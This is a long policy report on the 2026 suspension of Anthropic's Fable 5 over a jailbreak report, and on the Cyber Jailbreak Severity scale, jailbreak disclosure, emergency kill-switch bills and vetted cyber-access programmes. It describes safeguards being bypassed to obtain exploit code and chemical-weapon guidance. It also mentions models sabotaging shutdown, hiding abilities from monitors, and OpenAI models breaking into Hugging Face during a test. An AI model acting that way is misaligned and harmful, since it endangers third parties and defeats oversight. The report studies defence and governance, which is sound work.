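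Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might be diverted to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave officials a factual reason to worry about those services. But the law firm found no precedent for using that regulation against every foreign person.

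It is also doubtful that using a model counts as receiving an export. The deemed-export rule covers the "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or code. The rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though skilled people can reconstruct something like the source code from it. Three advisory opinions from the export-control bureau (2009, 2011 and 2014) treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

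The department's best counterargument rests on distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Someone who can copy much of a model's ability this way has arguably received some of the technology. But the bureau has said that potential access alone is not a release, and most users of Fable 5 were not distilling it. The legal basis looks weak for ordinary customers and much firmer for foreign employees who handle the weights.

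Members of the House wrote to the Commerce Department about the controls on 18 June. Their letter, published by Sam Liccardo's office as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), called the action a significant new use of export-control powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, before any court had settled the dispute.

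### Checking the jailbreak claim

According to Anthropic, the government acted on a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The dispute is over whether this gave an attacker anything new, not whether the safeguards failed.

Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could also write the exploit demonstration. If that is right, foreign intelligence services denied access to Fable 5 could get the same capabilities elsewhere, in China's case from a domestic company.

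This is good evidence about the cases in the report, but weaker evidence of what else the method could do. A bypass that works on easy flaws might also work on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, and trying it on such flaws would settle the question. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post describes no such test. The post also omits how many attempts each model needed and how much help it got. In its first statement, Anthropic called the vulnerabilities "previously known", so the weaker models may have met them in training.

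Anthropic then trained a new safety classifier in cooperation with the government. It reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the rest may yield information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also produces more false positives in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for these, but since misuse is rare, most of the extra blocks must affect programmers doing nothing wrong.

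When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If the company's comparison is sound, the new classifier did little to keep the reported information from an attacker. The classifier is useful mainly if the bypass could have led to something worse, a possibility Anthropic plays down. Its 99% block rate on a known technique is also weak evidence that it would block the next one.

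The Commerce Department's CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree both sets are "extraordinarily strong". The public has only Anthropic's account of this finding, because the administration had paused CAISI's public reports. Anthropic does not give the date of the tests. If CAISI already held this view of the old safeguards on 12 June, the suspension is hard to explain. Some later accounts overstate the finding. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, says CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, which goes beyond what Anthropic wrote.

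| Claim | Public support |
|---|---|
| The letter of 12 June did not explain the concern | Bloomberg saw a copy |
| The department consulted no other agencies formally | Kessler's testimony |
| By 12 June the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak | Anthropic alone |
| Weaker models could do everything shown in the report | Anthropic alone |
| The new classifier blocks over 99% of cases | Anthropic alone |
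| CAISI judged both sets of safeguards to be very strong | Anthropic alone |

At least one outsider, Katie Moussouris, has seen part of the Amazon report. Resilient Cyber mentions that Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, discussed her review on a podcast.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Officials have never published a technical explanation. The 26 June letter mentioned "diversion risks", meaning the models might reach the wrong users. At the July hearing, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. The only CAISI finding known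 to the public, however, favours Anthropic.

Anthropic objected on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, calling the finding a narrow jailbreak that revealed minor flaws. It argued that recalling models on such grounds would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

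The argument about the industry is hard to answer. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. A government that suspended a model whenever somebody found a jailbreak would have to suspend every model, so it needs a way to tell which jailbreaks are serious enough to justify a suspension.

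Anthropic's description of the finding is less reliable. The company at first mentioned only the identification of vulnerabilities, and did not mention the exploit code until its account of 30 June. It called the episode a borderline case of routine defensive work. But in July it published a list of cyber uses that puts exploit development among the high-risk activities Fable 5's classifiers should block. Finding flaws that other tools can already find is listed as low-risk, and Anthropic blocks activities in that group only in part, as a precaution.

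There is a reasonable case for acting first and checking afterwards. The department had a report that a very capable hacking model was open to misuse, and a wrong guess could have harmed people with no connection to Fable 5. But restricting foreigners was a poor response to that danger, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from people using it to repair software. Anthropic could have started on a fix sooner if the letter had specified the problem. By contrast, when the FDA revoked the emergency authorisation of hydroxychloroquine, its chief scientist explained why.

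The suspension had effects beyond the two models. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described an administration that opposes regulation but steers the industry case by case, without published rules. Some European lawmakers took the shutdown as proof that Washington holds a "kill switch" over technology they depend on. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June executive order. That path is supposed to be voluntary, so his remark supports those who call the 30-day review a licence in practice.

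Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, and committed its own technical staff and computing capacity to government testing. The executive order directs agencies to measure only what a model can do, so the settlement went further by adding a check on safeguards, though only for one company and on terms negotiated under pressure.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

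In June the two sides had no agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria:

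1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or help that significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
2. Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
3. Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once somebody has it.
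4. Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public method gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps secret gets 0.

The assessor adds up the scores, and the total determines the level. If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. The assessor may raise the calculated level, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software or if no fix is possible soon, but may not lower it.

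In Anthropic's worked example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a real flaw in common logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. In the versions set in that month, no other tool can find it, so the jailbreak is severe. In a version set today, every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is 0 and the same behaviour rates CJS-0.

Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the danger. If one extra point means three times the danger, for example, two mean nine times, so adding points amounts to multiplying risks. Stopping at zero capability gain fits this logic, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. But addition can hide differences in danger. A secret technique that gives experts serious help with one flaw might score 4, 0, 0 and 0. A technique that helps slightly with a few tasks, takes some skill to use and is fairly hard to find might score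 1 on everything. Unless someone uses the discretion to raise the first technique's score, both total 4, even though the first could do far more damage if it leaked.

The June report can serve as a test case.

| Criterion | What is known about the June report | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models did the same tasks, by Anthropic's account | 0 |
| Breadth | Several vulnerabilities, one kind of task | Low |
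| Ease of weaponisation | Nobody has said how much work a real attack would have taken | Unclear |
| Discoverability | Amazon's report was not public, but its researchers had the method within three days of release | Unclear |

On these facts the jailbreak would have been CJS-0, and the last three rows would not have counted. The dispute depends on a single score, and only Anthropic has described the comparison that supports it. An official who believed the technique would also work on harder targets would have given at least a 1. The scale would not have resolved the disagreement in June, but both sides would have known from it which experiment to run.

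Measuring against available tools makes sense for a single decision, since banning what everyone already has achieves little. Over time, though, it could let standards slip, because the baseline rises as models improve. A jailbreak that would have alarmed everyone in 2025 may rate CJS-0 in 2027 because three rival models have the same weakness, and each company could then cite the others to defend its own model. Log4Shell doesn't raise this problem because defenders have had years to repair it, but a new ability can spread among attackers long before defenders catch up.

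Anthropic modeled the CJS on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS base score describes the flaw and stays the same over time, whereas a CJS level falls as other tools catch up. Resilient Cyber argues that CVSS worked well as a common language but was a poor way to set priorities, because it ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system matters. One study it cites found that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) therefore estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. CISA has replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with a decision method that considers context.

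The jailbreak scale partly reflects this lesson, since ease of weaponisation and discoverability both bear on how soon an attack might come. But none of the four criteria covers whether someone is already using the jailbreak or where the model is running. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer-service chatbot with a model that can act on a company's live systems by itself. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in the chatbot could be a disaster in the second model.

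### Who scores a jailbreak, and who hears disputes

The July draft doesn't specify who does the scoring. In practice, developers grade reports about their own models, and they have reasons to grade low because they advertise how well their models withstand testing. The rule against lowering a calculated level stops a company from changing a CJS-3 to a CJS-1 after the calculation, but the company can still pick the four scores in its own favor. Researchers and governments have nowhere to appeal.

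Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the problem from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. He included redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several large developers. Even with those contacts, he finds that companies dispute how severe a jailbreak is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act.

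When Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both companies run reward programmes for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction. These programmes accept selected researchers, bind them to confidentiality and grade their findings against a rubric they cannot see. Under Anthropic's terms, a participant may not discuss even a repaired jailbreak without consent. If the same technique works on a competitor's model, it is unclear whether the researcher may warn that competitor. Google prefers feedback buttons inside its products because it considers fixing jailbreaks long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons but could not describe a method and received no confirmation that anyone had received the report.

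Anthropic's new jailbreak-reporting programme, on the reporting platform HackerOne, is much more open than its closed programme. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The new programme pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, since the suspension gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it could handle cyber reports. Anthropic has also promised to have a team monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class.

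Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent expert check disputed reports against a public rubric. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and published statistics would show how often it did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually hand the whole task to an outside body that receives reports, grades them, warns every affected developer at once and keeps the reports secret for a limited time while developers make repairs. The CERT Coordination Center has played this role for software since 1988. In July, a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to the center, though developers do not have to respond.

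An outside body would also make the scale more credible. The newsletter Resilient Cyber suggests moving it to an established security organisation such as OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws, now at version 0.8. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and admits to the bias. The objection to company ownership holds despite that bias, because Anthropic proposed the scale while recovering from a suspension that, by the scale's first criterion and Anthropic's own tests, should not have happened.

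There is no public sign that a government has adopted the scale or that a revised version has replaced the July draft. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and have asked other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks, which still lack a shared rubric.

### Two bills for an emergency power

A severity score can inform a decision to suspend a model, but suspension also requires legal authority, which two bipartisan bills introduced in the House on 23 July would provide. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead *The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which has a section on emergency orders. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) days after a frontier model hacked another AI company, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan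 bill* (2026) noted.

| | FRONTIER Act, Section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA |
| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" that has already occurred |
| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a new finding | None |
| Disclosure | Copy to Congress within 3 days; final orders and rescissions published | Report to Congress, with no deadline |
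| Review by the department | Hearing, with a decision within 30 days of the request | Petition within 48 hours, with an answer within 5 days |
| Review by a court | After a final order; constitutional claims at any time | Petition within 60 days of the order |
| Maximum civil penalty per day | $10 million | $20 million |

The FRONTIER Act's trigger is demanding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a serious crime or attack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. Help with a cyber or biological weapon counts only if the help is not otherwise publicly available, a condition similar to the scale's test of capability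 gain. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models holds, the June report would not have met the Act's trigger.

A Commerce secretary who disagreed could still have acted, because a provisional order requires only a preliminary determination. The secretary would have had to tell Anthropic which circumstances created the risk and what would end the order, and justify in writing any decision to skip advance notice. At a hearing, the company could have seen the information behind the order, and the department would have had to prove its case. These requirements would have addressed most of Anthropic's complaints about the June letter.

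They do not answer all of them. Had Lutnick issued a provisional order on 12 June, it could have lasted until 27 July. Anthropic could have asked him to rescind it and received an answer within 14 days, or requested a hearing and waited up to 30. Until he issued a final order, a court could have stopped him only if Anthropic challenged the power itself under the Constitution. The actual suspension lasted 18 days, so the bill would have improved the administrative process but probably not led to court review. If courts come to treat releasing a model as speech, that delay in court review could be a serious problem, because the Supreme Court's film-censorship rules require prompt judicial review.

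The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This provision is meant to prevent improvised measures like the June letter, but its effect depends on the ground the official gives. Lutnick cited diversion to foreign military intelligence in his letter, and a future secretary could cite the same ground and argue that the limit does not apply. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

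Lieu's bill covers a different set of incidents, including a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors, pursuing goals its developer did not intend, or acting in unintended ways that kill at least 10 people or cause $100 million in damage. Anything that happens in structured testing is exempt, so a report from researchers who got past a filter would not qualify. The exemption might also cover the intrusion that made the bill topical, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. The government could argue that a test ends once the model leaves its controlled environment.

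Lieu's bill would let companies go to court sooner, by petitioning a federal appeals court as soon as they receive an order. But an order would have no expiry date, and the department could reject a request for reconsideration by not answering for five days. The bill requires the response to be proportionate, and officials could cut off a single account or pattern of use where that is enough. Covered companies would have to maintain the technical means for this in advance. In June, Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

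In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment in May that would let ministers turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency, Computer Weekly reported. The American bills have moved slowly. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Without a new law, the Commerce Department can still send another letter like the one of 12 June, and Anthropic or any other developer would again have to comply before contesting it.

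## Verified access for security professionals

When the Commerce Department began lifting its controls in June, Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5 because officials could review a list of names faster than they could review a filter. Trusted access, which gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets, relies on the same shortcut. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), the leading laboratories were converging on this strategy by June. Anthropic started with a short list of organisations it picked itself, while OpenAI started with an identity check open to applicants.

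### Project Glasswing

Under *Project Glasswing*, announced on 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave 11 outside launch partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic chose the members, and Axios reported that other organisations spent the two months after the announcement lobbying for a place.

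In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose partners because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each new member had to meet security requirements before getting the model. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

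A small programme can protect many people by choosing partners whose software is widely used. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital can install the update without needing Mythos itself. But nobody in Glasswing will fix the scheduling program that the hospital's own staff wrote.

Anthropic reported early results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The roughly 50 original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic describes no outside check of the partners' total, but says six security firms did most of the checking for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

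| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had assessed | 1,752 |
| Assessed flaws that were real | 1,587 |
| Assessed flaws that were real and as serious as claimed | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 75 |

About nine in ten of the assessed findings were real, although the model had overrated the severity of more than a quarter. Some of the 530 reports went straight to maintainers without a human check, at the maintainers' request. Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic expected more patches to follow, since it was still early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, but some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

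Corporate customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic does not say how severe the flaws were, and it attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code. This suggests that the pace of repair depends at least as much on who maintains the software as on which model finds the flaws.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its programme on 5 February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI proposed relaxing its filters for people it had verified, because the wording of a request seldom shows whether its purpose is defensive. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, individuals could verify themselves on a website, and companies could apply through an OpenAI representative.

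A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The company said it did not think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it wanted objective criteria and, over time, automated decisions. Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones, according to a source in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

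OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses a known flaw in React, a common tool for building websites, to show what each access level allowed in May. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write code exploiting the flaw. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the code but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, available only to a smaller group, built a tool for attacking a live target and tried it on a test server.

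OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5, so the main benefit of the upper access level was fewer refusals. Glasswing's members, by contrast, got a model that nobody else could use.

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme, by then part of a product line called Daybreak, into two tiers. Many defenders had been facing high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue relaxes the filters on general models for everyday defensive work. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for work such as penetration testing, in which a defender attacks a system with its owner's permission. By 3 September thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). By comparison,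 Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion.

OpenAI's best-known result is harder to connect to verified access. In April it said its scanning tool, Codex Security, had contributed to fixing over 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws. The tool is a separate product, so the figure doesn't show what vetting users achieved. Unlike Anthropic's headline figure, it also counts flaws fixed rather than flaws found.

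### From application to loss of access

On 6 October Anthropic adopted open applications too. Its Cyber Verification Program had covered less capable models since the spring. Anthropic now expanded it to include Mythos and began moving Glasswing's members into the program's top tier. The table compares the two companies' procedures late in the year, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* and OpenAI's help pages describe them.

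| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Application | An administrator applies for the organisation; individuals can apply for the lowest tier | The same |
| Identity check | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; organisations also give their registration number | Identity verification for individuals; for organisations, a business check through the company Persona, then OpenAI's own review |
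| Lower tier | Defense Access: malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Daybreak Blue: similar work, with fewer refusals on some general models |
| Higher tiers | Red Team Access: penetration testing and writing exploits; Specialized Access: testing systems such as power grids | Daybreak Red: specialised cyber models; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |
| Target time for a decision | Two days for Defense; two weeks for Red Team, currently longer; none for Specialized | None on its help pages |
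| Monitoring | Anthropic retains data, and people review automated flags | Automated monitors look for suspicious activity |
| Loss of access | Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees violations | Individuals lose access if their account security or paid plan no longer qualifies; OpenAI can also decide against them on policy grounds |

The two-day target is short because Defense Access requires little evidence beyond identity and a description of the work. Red Team Access requires more evidence. A testing firm can qualify with an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services and a recent redacted report or client reference. Anthropic limits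 Red Team Access to 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access to 25. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until its number of users is back within the limit.

Approved users still face some filters. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, extortion and several other activities in every tier, and both companies warn that legitimate work may still be blocked. Organisations already exempt from data retention for Anthropic's strongest models can keep that exemption inside the programme, which leaves the company with less data to examine if one of their accounts is misused.

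### How far ahead was Mythos?

Restricting a model makes sense only if its abilities would give attackers something they lack. Some security practitioners doubted from the start that Anthropic's Mythos would. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, founder of the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos a real technical advance but thought the alarm went beyond the evidence. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several tests and had launched without a catastrophe.

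On 11 June 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence. It treats finding a flaw and exploiting one as separate abilities, because an attacker needs both and a model may be much better at one than the other.

For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and plotted each model's score against its release date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. It is therefore fairly certain that both models are ahead of the trend, though the size of their lead is uncertain.

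Epoch also explains why the two models had looked equal. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Glasswing partners received. Others used tests that could not separate the models because both scored near the maximum. Harder tests could, including ExploitBench, in which a model reads a description of a real flaw in V8, a JavaScript engine used in web browsers, and has to turn it into a working attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports significant gains in simulated attacks that take many steps. In one of those simulations, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had ever completed it.

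The evidence on finding flaws is weaker because strong models already scored near the maximum on every good benchmark. Epoch instead counted publicly recorded flaws at 21 notable organisations. The number rated high or critical exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. A better model could explain this jump, but so could a sudden increase in searching, for which Anthropic had just provided up to $100 million in credits. The security startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it unaided.

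The most informative case is curl, a widely used data-transfer program, because its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than the earlier tools. This is close to an ideal comparison, but one unusually well-checked project can't settle the matter.

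Epoch concludes that Mythos was a large advance in exploitation, and that its advantage in finding flaws was probably that it reported fewer false positives and judged severity better. These strengths are connected, because a model that can write an exploit can test a suspected flaw before reporting it, which saves human reviewers time.

These findings support restricting exploit development more tightly than scanning, as both companies' tiers now do. They also suggest that exclusion from Glasswing was less of a disadvantage, since a defender with a good public model could have found many of the same flaws. The benchmarks don't establish how much the exploitation lead would help a real attacker, since many of them supply a description of the flaw and one switches off standard protections. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), early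 users said that people still had to direct the models and check their output.

### What an identity check leaves open

A passport shows who an applicant is, but not whether she has permission to attack the server she names. Companies that sell synthetic DNA have the same difficulty when they check their customers. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But this confirmation comes from the applicant, and neither company lists contacting the system's owner among its steps. Organisations also attest to their own security controls, such as background checks on staff. Strictly speaking, the two companies verify only identity, registration and professional record.

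The companies can reply that verifying identity makes misuse riskier for the user. If a company verifies its users and keeps their logs, investigators can trace misuse to a named person, and a banned user cannot simply open another account. That should deter a professional with a career to lose, but it will do less to stop a foreign intelligence officer working through a front company or an honest tester who is later bribed.

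Thieves can also take over a verified account. OpenAI has required individual members to have a physical security key since 1 October. The secret on such a key can't leave the device, so tricking the owner into typing a password is not enough to get in. Anthropic limits many members' API keys (the codes that let software use a model) to seven days or less, and from 15 December it will stop accepting API keys in its lowest tier. These measures work better against theft than against sharing. A member can still run a friend's request, and on Anthropic's Team plans the special access automatically applies to every user in the organisation.

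The checks themselves can go wrong. OpenAI admits that it removed access from some Daybreak Blue accounts after correcting a fault in its verification process, and apologised for the disruption. Members had to apply again under the current rules. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user says they had approved access for over a month, lost it through the fault and then failed the new check. OpenAI has not said whether the fault had let in people who should have failed. Outsiders cannot tell whether the new check wrongly rejected this user or the old one wrongly approved them.

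### The head start and those who wait

The main argument for restricting access is that defenders who get a strong model months before attackers do can repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The CSIS think-tank report *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says that, according to most assessments, China will have such models in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't already. Epoch's figure of a seven-month lead over the trend suggests a similar period.

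Mozilla's 271 repairs show that a partner can make good use of a head start. The open-source figures are less encouraging, since a flaw still unpatched when attackers catch up is as dangerous as before. The head start also excludes most defenders by design. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even OpenAI's 2,000 organisations and workspaces are only about 1% of 200,000, the lowest reading of that estimate. In an action plan for cyber defence, OpenAI rejected both unrestricted release and limiting these abilities to a few selected organisations.

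Most defenders outside Glasswing waited from 7 April to 6 October for direct access to an unfiltered or less filtered Mythos. Both companies shortened the wait by offering a model's results without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest when a user can steer the model directly. A tool that runs Mythos in the background and returns only a proposed patch is much less useful to an attacker. Anthropic's corporate customers have been able to scan their own code this way since 21 August.

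OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program does something similar through security firms and consultancies. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare among the partners. The partner uses the model for the customer and reviews the findings, and the customer never gets access to the model. This suits a water company with two technicians who would have little time to learn the model, but it works poorly for an independent researcher whose work consists of following up odd results herself.

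Individuals also cannot apply for either company's higher tiers. At OpenAI, this prevents them from using the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, without the standard filters, which remain in place under Daybreak Blue. Anthropic includes Mythos 5.2 in every tier, so a lone researcher can currently get more from Anthropic, even though its original design was more exclusive. In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for organisations short of money, starting in the United States and aiming for customers to use it within six months.

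Foreign defenders face further obstacles. Daybreak is not available in every region. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company weighs an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access together with the US government, so a British power company's request to test its own grid may depend partly on officials in Washington. Verification covers the organisation and the person applying, so Anthropic would still not learn the nationality of every employee, which it could not establish in June.

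### Who chooses, and by what criteria

Early access is also a commercial advantage. The security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Glasswing, while some of their competitors were not. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" for this reason, and noted that selective access lets them earn money from abilities they consider too dangerous to sell freely.

The companies can defend their role in deciding who gets access. Until filters are good enough for a general release, someone has to decide, and the developer knows the model best. OpenAI states that no contract or purchase guarantees access. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best placed to do such work. But the two companies already apply different standards, so one could reject an applicant that the other would accept. Anthropic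 is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, while OpenAI counts defence and law-enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users.

Executive Order 14409 gives officials a say in choosing "trusted partners" but sets no criteria. In an October article for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed that the US standards agency NIST publish function-based criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA. Liu argues that nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible if no standard exists.

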